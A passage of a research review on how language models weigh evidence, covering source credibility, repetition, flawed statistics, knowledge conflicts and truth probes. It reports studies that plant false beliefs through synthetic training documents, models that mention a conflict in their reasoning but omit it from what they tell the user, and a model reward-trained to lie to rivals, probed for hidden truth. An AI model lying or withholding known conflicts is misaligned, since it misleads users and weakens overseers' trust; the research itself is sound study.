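A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the correct answer. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%. Another single false rule gave a score of 55.6%, so training can still favor the correct answer when the errors are consistent. The comparison with news is loose, but it suggests that training may filter out scattered mistakes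 better than systematic ones.

Other experiments vary the number or wording of documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B treated 8% of a set of false facts as true after training on one document about each, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Most of the gain therefore came within the first 100 documents. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same text helped for only about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply, but that models with at least 7 billion parameters kept improving until about 40 exposures when the text was paraphrased.

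*Believe It or Not* (2025) kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about the false claims, but it greatly improved how well they connected those claims with their other knowledge. All the documents came from the same invented description, like one agency's story told in many ways in the bridge example, so the result shows the effect of variety and not of independent support.

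Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news that included copied lies. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on each claim either every time it appeared or only the first time. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people in the first case and 83% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But the simulation also stored accepted claims and trained the model on them again, so a claim accepted once could still be repeated many times, and the result is little evidence of what a single exposure does. They also asked models to judge reports given in a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all of the lies after three differently worded reports and 76% after three identical ones. This shows sensitivity to wording, not necessarily to the number of sources, since differently worded reports can share a source.

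A direct test would use claims about invented places and put each claim in 100 training documents, in one of three ways:

| | Documents | Different wordings | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrites | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Separate reports | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rewrites would all credit the same agency, while each separate report would name its own witness. The rewrites and separate reports would have to match in length, style and amount of detail, because separate reports normally add information as well as support. Comparing reprints with rewrites would show the effect of wording, and comparing rewrites with separate reports would show the effect of sources. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) made a similar comparison inside prompts, using copies, rewordings and documents of different genres.

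The model would also need training in which tracking sources is useful. As in the experiment with tags, an earlier training stage could teach it that claims with many sources usually fit later questions and copied claims often don't. Running the test with and without that stage would show whether ordinary pretraining had already taught this.

Afterwards, researchers could compare how often the model repeats each kind of claim and how many contrary documents it takes to change its answer. The second measure matters because a model may give the same answer whether more or less evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction with evidence in prompts. Researchers could also train a probe to distinguish claims that appeared in rewrites from those that appeared in separate reports, then test it on claims held out of its training. Since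 every claim would have appeared 100 times, the probe could not rely on frequency, and its success would be direct evidence that activations carry information about independent support.

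## How models weigh sources given in the prompt

When a prompt names the source of a claim, a model can take the source into account even if it has stored nothing about that source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources to test which kinds affect a model's answers. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Because she is fictional, the model has no stored date that would favour either table.

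The tables named a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account as their source. The researchers compared the probability of an answer with and without these names:

source preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.5 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.7 when a civil registry supports 1986 and a social media account supports 1987, the preference for the registry is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

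The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available", and 11 preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media last. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation. This preference disappeared when the same numbers were presented as article IDs, so it was not just an effect of large numbers.

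The government agencies were specific to each table's subject (a civil registry for personal details, for example), whereas the newspapers were general. The preference for government sources may therefore partly reflect their greater relevance.

### Repetition and independent support

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether extra support for the social media answer could outweigh a government agency. Naming a second account above the same table changed the average preference by 6 points. Printing the table twice changed it by 34 points under two different accounts and by 30 under the same account. With a second copy of the table, all 13 models favoured the social media answer. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of accounts behind it.

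An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to minimise

0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition).

Here "original" means the unmodified model's answer probabilities without repetition, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from them. So the copy learned to answer as if the repeated table appeared only once. It was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources and tested with agencies and social media accounts. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when an agency's table conflicted with a social media account's, and by 79% when an agency's table conflicted with one that had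 no source. In the second case, the copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency.

This is a good remedy for copied text, but it could make a model ignore real corroboration. Suppose that two answers are equally likely beforehand and that each report is right 65% of the time. After one report, its answer has a probability of 0.65. After three independent reports that agree, the probability is

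0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 0.86.

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.65. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared models' answers with exact probabilities in artificial worlds that contained reports of this reliability. Following an instruction to count each source once did not always bring a model closer to the correct probability. The benefit depended on how the model treated the reports without the instruction.

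Metales and colleagues found a similar problem with notes saying that reports were copied. After one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims about invented people. When it was given three copies with a note that they were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people. If the note had only led the model to count the copies as one report, acceptance should have stayed near 64%, so the model apparently treated the note as a warning.

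The note had no effect on smaller models, but they accepted far more lies when reports were repeated. Replacing one report with three identical reports from different outlets raised the share of lies accepted from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 21% to 90% in phi4. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies, while phi4 accepted 62%. In an experiment by Schuster and colleagues, however, a second copy from the same account was enough to change Llama 3.2 3B's preference. The difference may come from the task, since Schuster and colleagues asked the model to choose between two answers, while Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true. Either way, the effect of repetition in one format doesn't tell us much about its effect in another.

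Some models respond to whether sources are independent when the prompt includes that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on scenarios that trace each report back to an original record. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2 percentage points, adding a second speaker who passed on the same record changed them by 6, and giving the second speaker a separate record changed them by 59. The effect of a separate record was 75 points in GPT-5.4 and 42 in GPT-6 Sol. However, a typical set of news articles doesn't show which ones share a source.

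### Recognising the better source and following it

Zhang and colleagues also gave their sources track records. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which of the sources' conflicting reports it supported. Then they swapped the records. With two possible answers, being right half the time is no better than guessing, so a model should follow the more accurate source if nothing else favours either answer. Its choice should therefore reverse every time the records are swapped, an effect of 100 points.

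Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the swap reversed all its choices. Swapping the records had an effect of 33 points in Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points in GPT-5.4, although both identified the better source almost every time.

The Qwen models failed partly because of how the prompt presented the facts. Restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of a swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Putting the same facts into a structured record made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. So information that a model can report may not affect its answer until the prompt makes the connection explicit.

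A model's choices can also depend on sources without any internal variable for credibility. The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found could come from separate learned associations, one for registries, another for newspapers and so on. Researchers would have evidence for a credibility variable if they found an internal signal that responds in the same way to different signs of credibility, such as an official name and a good track record, and if altering that signal changed the model's answer.

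Studies of authority come closer to such evidence. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models wrong hints on medical questions, attributed to people with different levels of expertise. The hints swayed the models more when the stated expertise was greater. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) computed a direction from the difference in activations between high- and low-expertise personas. Subtracting this direction reduced a model's deference to experts, and adding it made endorsements from less credible people more persuasive.

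It is less clear what these directions represent. The example prompts in *Who Endorsed It?* give the same answer in two styles without labeling the personas, so the direction may represent the way experts write. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without an endorsement. Its direction therefore includes the effect of adding any endorsement at all, as the paper points out.

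### Four sources in a work chat

Style matters because most text comes without a track record, so a reader often has to judge a claim by how its author supports it. Earlier models seemed to give this support surprisingly little weight. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and measured how often a model's answer agreed with each passage. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a passage made little difference to this rate or even reduced it. Adding a sentence stating that the text was about the question raised it considerably.

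Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that more recent models respond strongly to a description of methods. They wrote group chats in which a senior person, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party give conflicting numbers for a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. Each chat ends with someone asking the AI assistant for its best estimate. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

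They measured the analyst's pull on the estimate as

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others).

For example, if the analyst puts retention at 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, the others average 46%. An estimate of 46% gives a pull of 0, 75% gives 1, and 60.5%, halfway between, gives 0.5.

In the simplest version, the analyst just reports a number from "my churn model". In another, the analyst mentions 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, a statistical correction, and a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. When the analyst alone disagreed with the others, these details raised the average pull by 0.45. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the pull by only about 0.02, and the senior person's status had practically no effect. Technical language alone had little influence, since citing methods that did not suit the question barely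 increased the pull.

The main test kept the good methodology but replaced the interval with one from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard formula shows what is wrong with it. For a proportion of 0.75 in a sample of 2,400, the interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017.

The interval should therefore be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need about 8 million accounts.

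The flaws in the other two domains are harder to spot. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports p = 0.00003. If half the regions get the campaign, there are only 3,432 ways to choose them, so a test that compares the result with every possible choice can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't indicate that the analyst used such a test. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible because measurement error should limit the correlation to about 0.75, yet they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87. A correlation of 0.97 is suspicious, but their evidence doesn't show it's impossible.

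When the six models were given only the claim and asked to review it for statistical problems, they named the specific flaw in at least 95% of the retention cases but almost never in the advertising cases. In the disease cases, GPT-5.4 named it 20% of the time and the other five models 75% to 97% of the time. All six also criticised every valid claim, so only naming the right flaw counts as evidence of detection.

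In the group chats, impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones did, compared with the same methodology without statistics. This average hides a large difference between domains. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where 25% would be an equal share:

| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: suspicious |
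|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should count for no more than missing ones. On retention, Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4 essentially met this standard. When asked which source was most credible, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time when the analyst's interval was valid and 52% when it was impossible. So some models did act on errors they could detect, at least where the problem was clear from the numbers alone.

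The disease chats provide the best evidence that models can recognize a flaw in a claim but fail to use that knowledge. Opus identified the excessive correlation in 96% of the separate reviews, yet in the chats the analyst had more influence when citing this correlation than when citing the realistic one. However, models were asked to find faults in a single claim in the reviews, whereas in the chats they were given four claims and asked for an estimate. They may have missed the flaw because nobody asked them to look for it, rather than because there were more sources.

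The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes detected a flaw and relied on the analyst anyway. They questioned the impossible retention interval in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, and still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those. In one case, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but gave the analyst's figure significant weight. The percentages are rough because another model classified the reasoning, and its labels for whether a source was questioned agreed only moderately with a human's.

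### Probes for methods and numbers

Pradhan and Goley then looked for these distinctions in the activations of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained mass-mean probes on the last token of the prompt, one to separate suitable from unsuitable methodology and one to separate valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another. At layer 8 of 64, the average AUROCs were:

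| Probe | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology, in the chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Validity of the numbers, in the chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Validity of the numbers, claim alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The methodology probe still transferred well after the researchers removed either length or the density of technical terms from the activations, so it was not simply measuring one of these. It may have been detecting suitable methods, but the suitable descriptions also contained more concrete information about the data, such as the period covered, and the probe could have been detecting that instead.

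When the models see a claim alone, their activations separate valid from impossible numbers within each domain, but no single direction represents "impossible" in all three. The last row of the table can suggest that the models represent the validity of numbers in general, because Pradhan and Goley scored these probes by how far they were above or below chance. A probe that ranked every claim backwards, with an AUROC of 0, therefore counted as 1, and probes trained on the disease claims ranked every claim in the other two domains backwards. The ordinary AUROCs for all six pairs of domains average about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo.

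Probes transferred well between the retention and advertising claims, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 1.00. But both impossible versions contain very small p-values (0.0000001 for retention and 0.00003 for advertising) and the valid versions don't, so the probes may just have detected long strings of zeros.

In the chats, even this transfer largely disappeared, which Pradhan and Goley interpret as the model suppressing the signal. But a probe trained and tested on retention chats still separated valid from impossible intervals with an AUROC of 0.995 in OLMo. The information about that particular interval was therefore still present, and only the part that transferred to other domains had disappeared. The last token also comes long after the analyst's message in a chat, so some information may never have reached it. Probing the end of the analyst's message would show whether the signal was present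 there and later faded.

### Tracing the analyst's influence

To see what the models use, Pradhan and Goley turned to causal tracing, with noise in place of a second prompt. They added the noise to the tokens that describe the analyst's methods and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. Then they restored the original activations at one layer and group of tokens at a time, and calculated

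recovery = (restored estimate − corrupted estimate) / (original estimate − corrupted estimate).

They measured recovery using the expected first digit of the estimate. If that digit was 7 originally, fell to 5 with the noise and rose to 6 after a layer was restored, the recovery would be 0.5. They skipped the model's reasoning so that it would give the digit immediately.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's text had the largest effect in earlier layers, and restoring the last token mattered more from about layer 50. Information from the message apparently reached the position where the model writes its answer around that layer. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical. A separate analysis found that Qwen's components boosted the analyst's figure when the methodology was suitable, but it found no counteracting signal when the statistics were impossible.

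The noise test shows that the analyst's text affects the estimate, but not that it does so through the methodology direction, because the noise also disrupts the sample size and other details in the text. Adding or subtracting the methodology direction while leaving the text unchanged would be a more direct test.

The effect of the analyst's text almost vanished when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Pradhan and Goley describe this as consensus controlling how much the model responds to methodology. Part of the change is arithmetic, though. If the other sources already give 80%, the analyst's 75% is little reason for a model to change its estimate much, however good the methods are.

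### What an instruction to check can do

The researchers also added instructions to the prompt. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. The most specific instruction was a checklist that told the model to compare the precision of each result with its sample size, look for correlations that were too high, and check whether the methods were appropriate. It describes the planted flaws closely, so it shows what a model can do with a strong hint. These are the values of the analyst's pull without and with the checklist:

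| Model | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models more sceptical in general but not more discerning. This partly fits Sonnet and Opus, which also gave much less weight to valid evidence. But the difference between the weight given to valid statistics and to impossible ones grew in all six models. It rose from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4 with almost no drop in the weight given to valid claims. The checklist prompt therefore helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, although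 Qwen and OLMo also gave the impossible statistics more weight than before.

### Is trusting good methodology a mistake?

Giving more weight to an analyst who explains the data and methods is usually sensible. Someone who has analysed 2,400 accounts probably knows more about a company's retention than a manager with a general impression. Pradhan and Goley agree that this weighting is reasonable in itself. People rarely recalculate every confidence interval they read. Published statistics are mostly consistent, so a model trained on published text would gain little from checking them.

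The argument against this default is that a description of careful work is easy to write. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attributing evidence to a source changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the prompt confirms the attribution. A model that responds to the description and not to the numbers would be easy to manipulate, especially when no competing claim is as detailed as the false one.

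It is less clear how much an impossible interval should reduce the analyst's influence. If the analyst mistyped it, the estimate of 75% could still be the best available. If the analyst invented the data, the estimate deserves less weight than one given without statistics, and even the models that treated impossible statistics like missing ones gave it too much weight. The chats can't settle this because they have no correct answer. A better test would use tasks with known answers, include both typing errors and invented data, and measure whether checking the numbers makes the final estimates more accurate.

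## When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Schuster and colleagues used tables about fictional people so that no stored fact could favour either side. On real subjects, a model usually has a stored answer, which the prompt can contradict. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and call what the model has stored in its weights its parametric knowledge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example in which the sentence "The capital of France is London" comes before a question about France. To detect the conflict, a model would have to keep track of both the fact it learned in training and the claim it has just read.

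### Detecting a conflict

To create a passage that contradicts a model, researchers first need to know what the model would answer without it. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) asked models questions with no passage and recorded the answers. They then asked each question again after a passage that either supported the model's answer or stated a different one. In their main dataset, NQSwap, the conflicting passages have the answer replaced with another name, so a paragraph about Surat might stay the same except that it places the city in Peru.

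Probes were trained to distinguish prompts that contradict what the model knows from prompts that don't, using the activation at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, started to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14.

The probe might be detecting edited text rather than a conflict with the model's memory. In NQSwap, every conflicting passage contains a swapped name and no agreeing passage does. The new name may fit badly with the rest of the paragraph, and a probe could detect this even if the model had learned nothing about the subject. A good control would swap names in passages about subjects absent from the model's training data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that conflict probes trained on knowledge-editing datasets also worked on retrieved passages, which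 makes it less likely that the probes rely on a quirk of a single dataset.

Zhao and colleagues then compared conflicting prompts where the model followed the passage with those where it kept its own answer. Between about layers 20 and 30, activations were more skewed when the model followed the passage, meaning that a few numbers were large and most were small. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length as vectors, but the first is more skewed. The reason for this difference is unknown.

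A probe could also predict which source the model would use, and its accuracy rose until layer 16. Because accuracy at detecting conflicts peaked two layers earlier, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects a conflict before choosing a source. A two-layer gap between different probes is weak evidence for that order. The probe that predicts the source may also be measuring how well the model knows the subject, since a weakly stored fact should be easier to override.

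### Steering between the passage and memory

If activations reveal which source a model will use, editing them might make it use the other one. Some earlier work looked for attention heads that promote either the answer in the passage or the remembered one. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a later finding that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so intervening on a single head is unreliable.

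Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used sparse-autoencoder features instead. They collected activations from conflicting prompts and picked out the features that were most informative about whether the model would follow the passage or its memory. They assigned each feature to the side on which it was more active on average. If z is a feature's current activity and a is its average on its own side, steering towards memory makes two changes:

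amount removed from a passage feature = min(z, a)

amount added to a memory feature = max(a − z, 0).

For example, a passage feature with an activity of 2 and an average of 3 loses 2, which switches it off. A memory feature with an activity of 4 and an average of 5 gains 1. The researchers then convert these adjustments into a change in the model's activation, multiply that change by a chosen strength and add it at the last token in several layers. To steer towards the passage, they swap the roles of the two sets of features.

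The table gives the percentage of answers on NQSwap that matched the remembered answer or the passage's answer:

| Model | Remembered, no steering | Remembered, steered to memory | Passage, no steering | Passage, steered to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 48% | 43% | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22% | 44% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 44% | 46% | 74% |

The effects are large, but steering towards memory still produced the remembered answer less than half the time. Including examples of the desired behaviour in Llama-3-8B's prompt worked almost as well on this dataset, with success rates of 44% for memory and 73% for the passage.

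When the researchers only removed the unwanted features, the model never gave either answer. They take this as a sign that they had removed the original behaviour, but general damage to the model would have the same result. Adding the desired features without removing the others worked worse than not steering at all.

The researchers' conflict probe also became less accurate after they steered Llama-3-8B towards memory at layer 15, and more accurate after they steered it towards the passage. So the probe may partly measure how strongly the passage's answer is influencing the model, and not just whether the passage and the model's memory disagree.

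### Why detection does not settle who is right

A conflict is symmetrical. If the passage and the model disagree, either could be wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't favour one over the other. Suppose that the model's memory is right with probability m, the passage is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the model's memory is

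m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)c].

For the country Surat is in, m might be 0.9 and c 0.7, which gives a 79% chance that memory is right. Surat's mayor may have changed since training, so m might be only 0.4 for the mayor's name. With the same passage, the chance that memory is right falls to 22%. A perfect conflict detector would give the same output in both cases, although the model should keep its answer in the first and change it in the second.

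The model's memory may also be inconsistent. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) argues that facts that are disputed or change over time should leave conflicting versions in the weights. Pham (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found that models often resolve such conflicts in the final layers, but that interventions were much less effective on real conflicts than on artificial ones. Results from experiments that swap names may therefore not apply to real disputes.

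A model may weigh evidence badly even when it registers a conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) could tell from models' activations when passages in a prompt contradicted each other, but the models still tended to favour whichever evidence came first.

### Telling the user about a conflict

A model that can't settle a conflict can still point it out. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how openly GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. They scored whether a model attempted the task and whether it flagged a conflict between the document's central claim and the model's own knowledge. They also checked whether a model that refused proposed a concrete alternative, and whether one that attempted the task corrected the claim, made clear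 which statements came from the document, and gave readers enough information to check the claim.

The researchers began with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents defending the wrong answers. One question concerns a young man with a stab wound whose symptoms point to pressure on the heart. Doctors should drain the sac around it, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user asks for help adding the document either to personal study notes or to an emergency department's protocol.

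In a simpler multiple-choice test, which also included two older sets of conflicts, about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Models that flagged it were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without comment, but Gemini and Qwen also sometimes flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their written reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude mentioned them more often in the explanation.

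In the realistic tasks, the models were much more open about errors when the document was less plausible. The five models rated each document's plausibility from 0 to 3, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The rate of flagging fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, while the share of tasks the models attempted rose from about 80% to nearly 100%. Flagging fell in all five models, but Sonnet accounted for almost all of the rise in attempted tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, whereas Sonnet refused more often.

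The link with plausibility comes partly from how plausibility was rated. The top rating means that a document agrees with established knowledge, so a model that gives this rating to a false document has already missed the error and is unlikely to flag it. Ratings from human experts would provide a better test. The study also can't show whether a model that doesn't flag a conflict failed to notice it or noticed it and didn't mention it. Researchers could investigate this by running conflict probes on the open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek.

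### Truth directions after a premise

A passage can also change where a later sentence falls along a truth direction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using premises that support or contradict an answer. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that the northern hemisphere has winter in December support the answer that New York's shortest day falls in December.

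A logistic-regression probe trained on Llama-2-7B gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared without premises. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. The probe's direction was therefore sensitive to context, even though its training data contained no premises.

The researchers also tried prompts that called the true premises incorrect. The premises should no longer support the answer if the model relied on the prompt, but the denial should make no difference if the model relied on its own knowledge. The average for supported answers fell to 0.59, so about two thirds of the increase disappeared. The model's activations seem to reflect both the statements in the prompt and the model's prior knowledge. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning shifted the later layers towards following the prompt.

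Irrelevant facts also moved the probe's probability, by about 90% as much as relevant premises did, and strings of random characters moved it about as much as relevant premises. These figures measure the size of each shift but not its direction, so shifts up and down don't cancel out. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced the figures to 58% for irrelevant facts and 52% for random characters. Context can therefore change a truth probe's output without giving the model any reason to change its judgment.

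Schouten and colleagues tested whether the direction has a causal role by moving the activations of true premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. The probability of answers that followed from those premises fell by up to about 10 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it shows that the model uses this direction, or something correlated with it, when it judges later statements.

### Rotation and magnitude

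Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether context changes the truth direction itself. They instructed four models to support each statement in one run and refute it in another, both with and without a passage. They then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, and compared the resulting vectors by their lengths and by the angle between them:

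θ = arccos[(v_with · v_without) / (|v_with| |v_without|)].

If the vector is (1, 0) without the passage and (1, 1) with it, the passage rotates it by 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long.

The two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle ones. In some datasets, they moved apart again in later layers. Passages that contradicted stored knowledge rotated the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random text, while agreeing passages rotated it between about 10 degrees less and 2.5 degrees more. However, agreeing passages lengthened the vector more than contradictory ones in three of the four models.

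However, neither measurement depends on which response is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, so the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths stay the same. The results therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, not how it changes a representation of truth. The angle also has the weakness that Ying and colleagues found in ordinary cosines.

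### When answers swap places

The most dramatic changes appear in conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". They trained a probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and computed

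margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer).

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science, so the probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the true one. To separate the two, they added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, with labels still based on the real facts.

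They then tested the improved probe on prewritten conversations. In one, an assistant talks about its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but its ranking reversed on questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

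The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because the study counts denying subjective experience as the factual answer, which is disputed. The "you" in these questions may also refer to the character in the conversation, for whom a different answer could be correct. The chakra conversation is therefore better evidence that the ranking reversed on false claims.

Conversations the model had not written produced similar reversals. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the ranking switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories produced much weaker shifts. The conversational effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers tested only a few conversations, so we don't know how common such reversals are in ordinary use.

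### A reversed probe can still leave the truth readable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can reverse even when the model has not lost track of the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should report it honestly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be learning either one. With a rival, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true value and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

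Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including some from conversations with rivals, so its higher score may not be entirely due to separating truth from the expected answer.

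Similar problems can arise when researchers compare prompts. For one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on cases with rivals, while a probe trained under different instructions scored 0.986 on the same cases. Both probes scored perfectly on new cases with allies. The model's activations were the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of probe.

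The successful probe may only have detected a copy of the value in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to compare the lengths of two queues to work out the value. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation still recovered the value perfectly in Gemma-2-9B, but only in deeper layers. None of the models lied reliably in this version, so it is not a complete replication. In the original game, steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is also little evidence that the model used that direction.

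Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training guards against the simplest version of this error, but it may not be enough. An opposite-day instruction reverses every answer, whereas a character who believes in chakras gives unusual answers only on certain topics. A probe could distinguish the truth from opposite-day answers and still confuse it with the character's answers. A better approach would be to train the probe on several role-play conversations, with labels based on the real world, and test it on new characters and topics.

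### Changed belief or truth within the conversation?

The reversals could mean that the model has come to treat a false claim as true. Alternatively, the model may represent what is true within the conversation, or what the current speaker would say, much as a reader keeps track of what a character believes. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so even a changed belief would not carry over to the next conversation.

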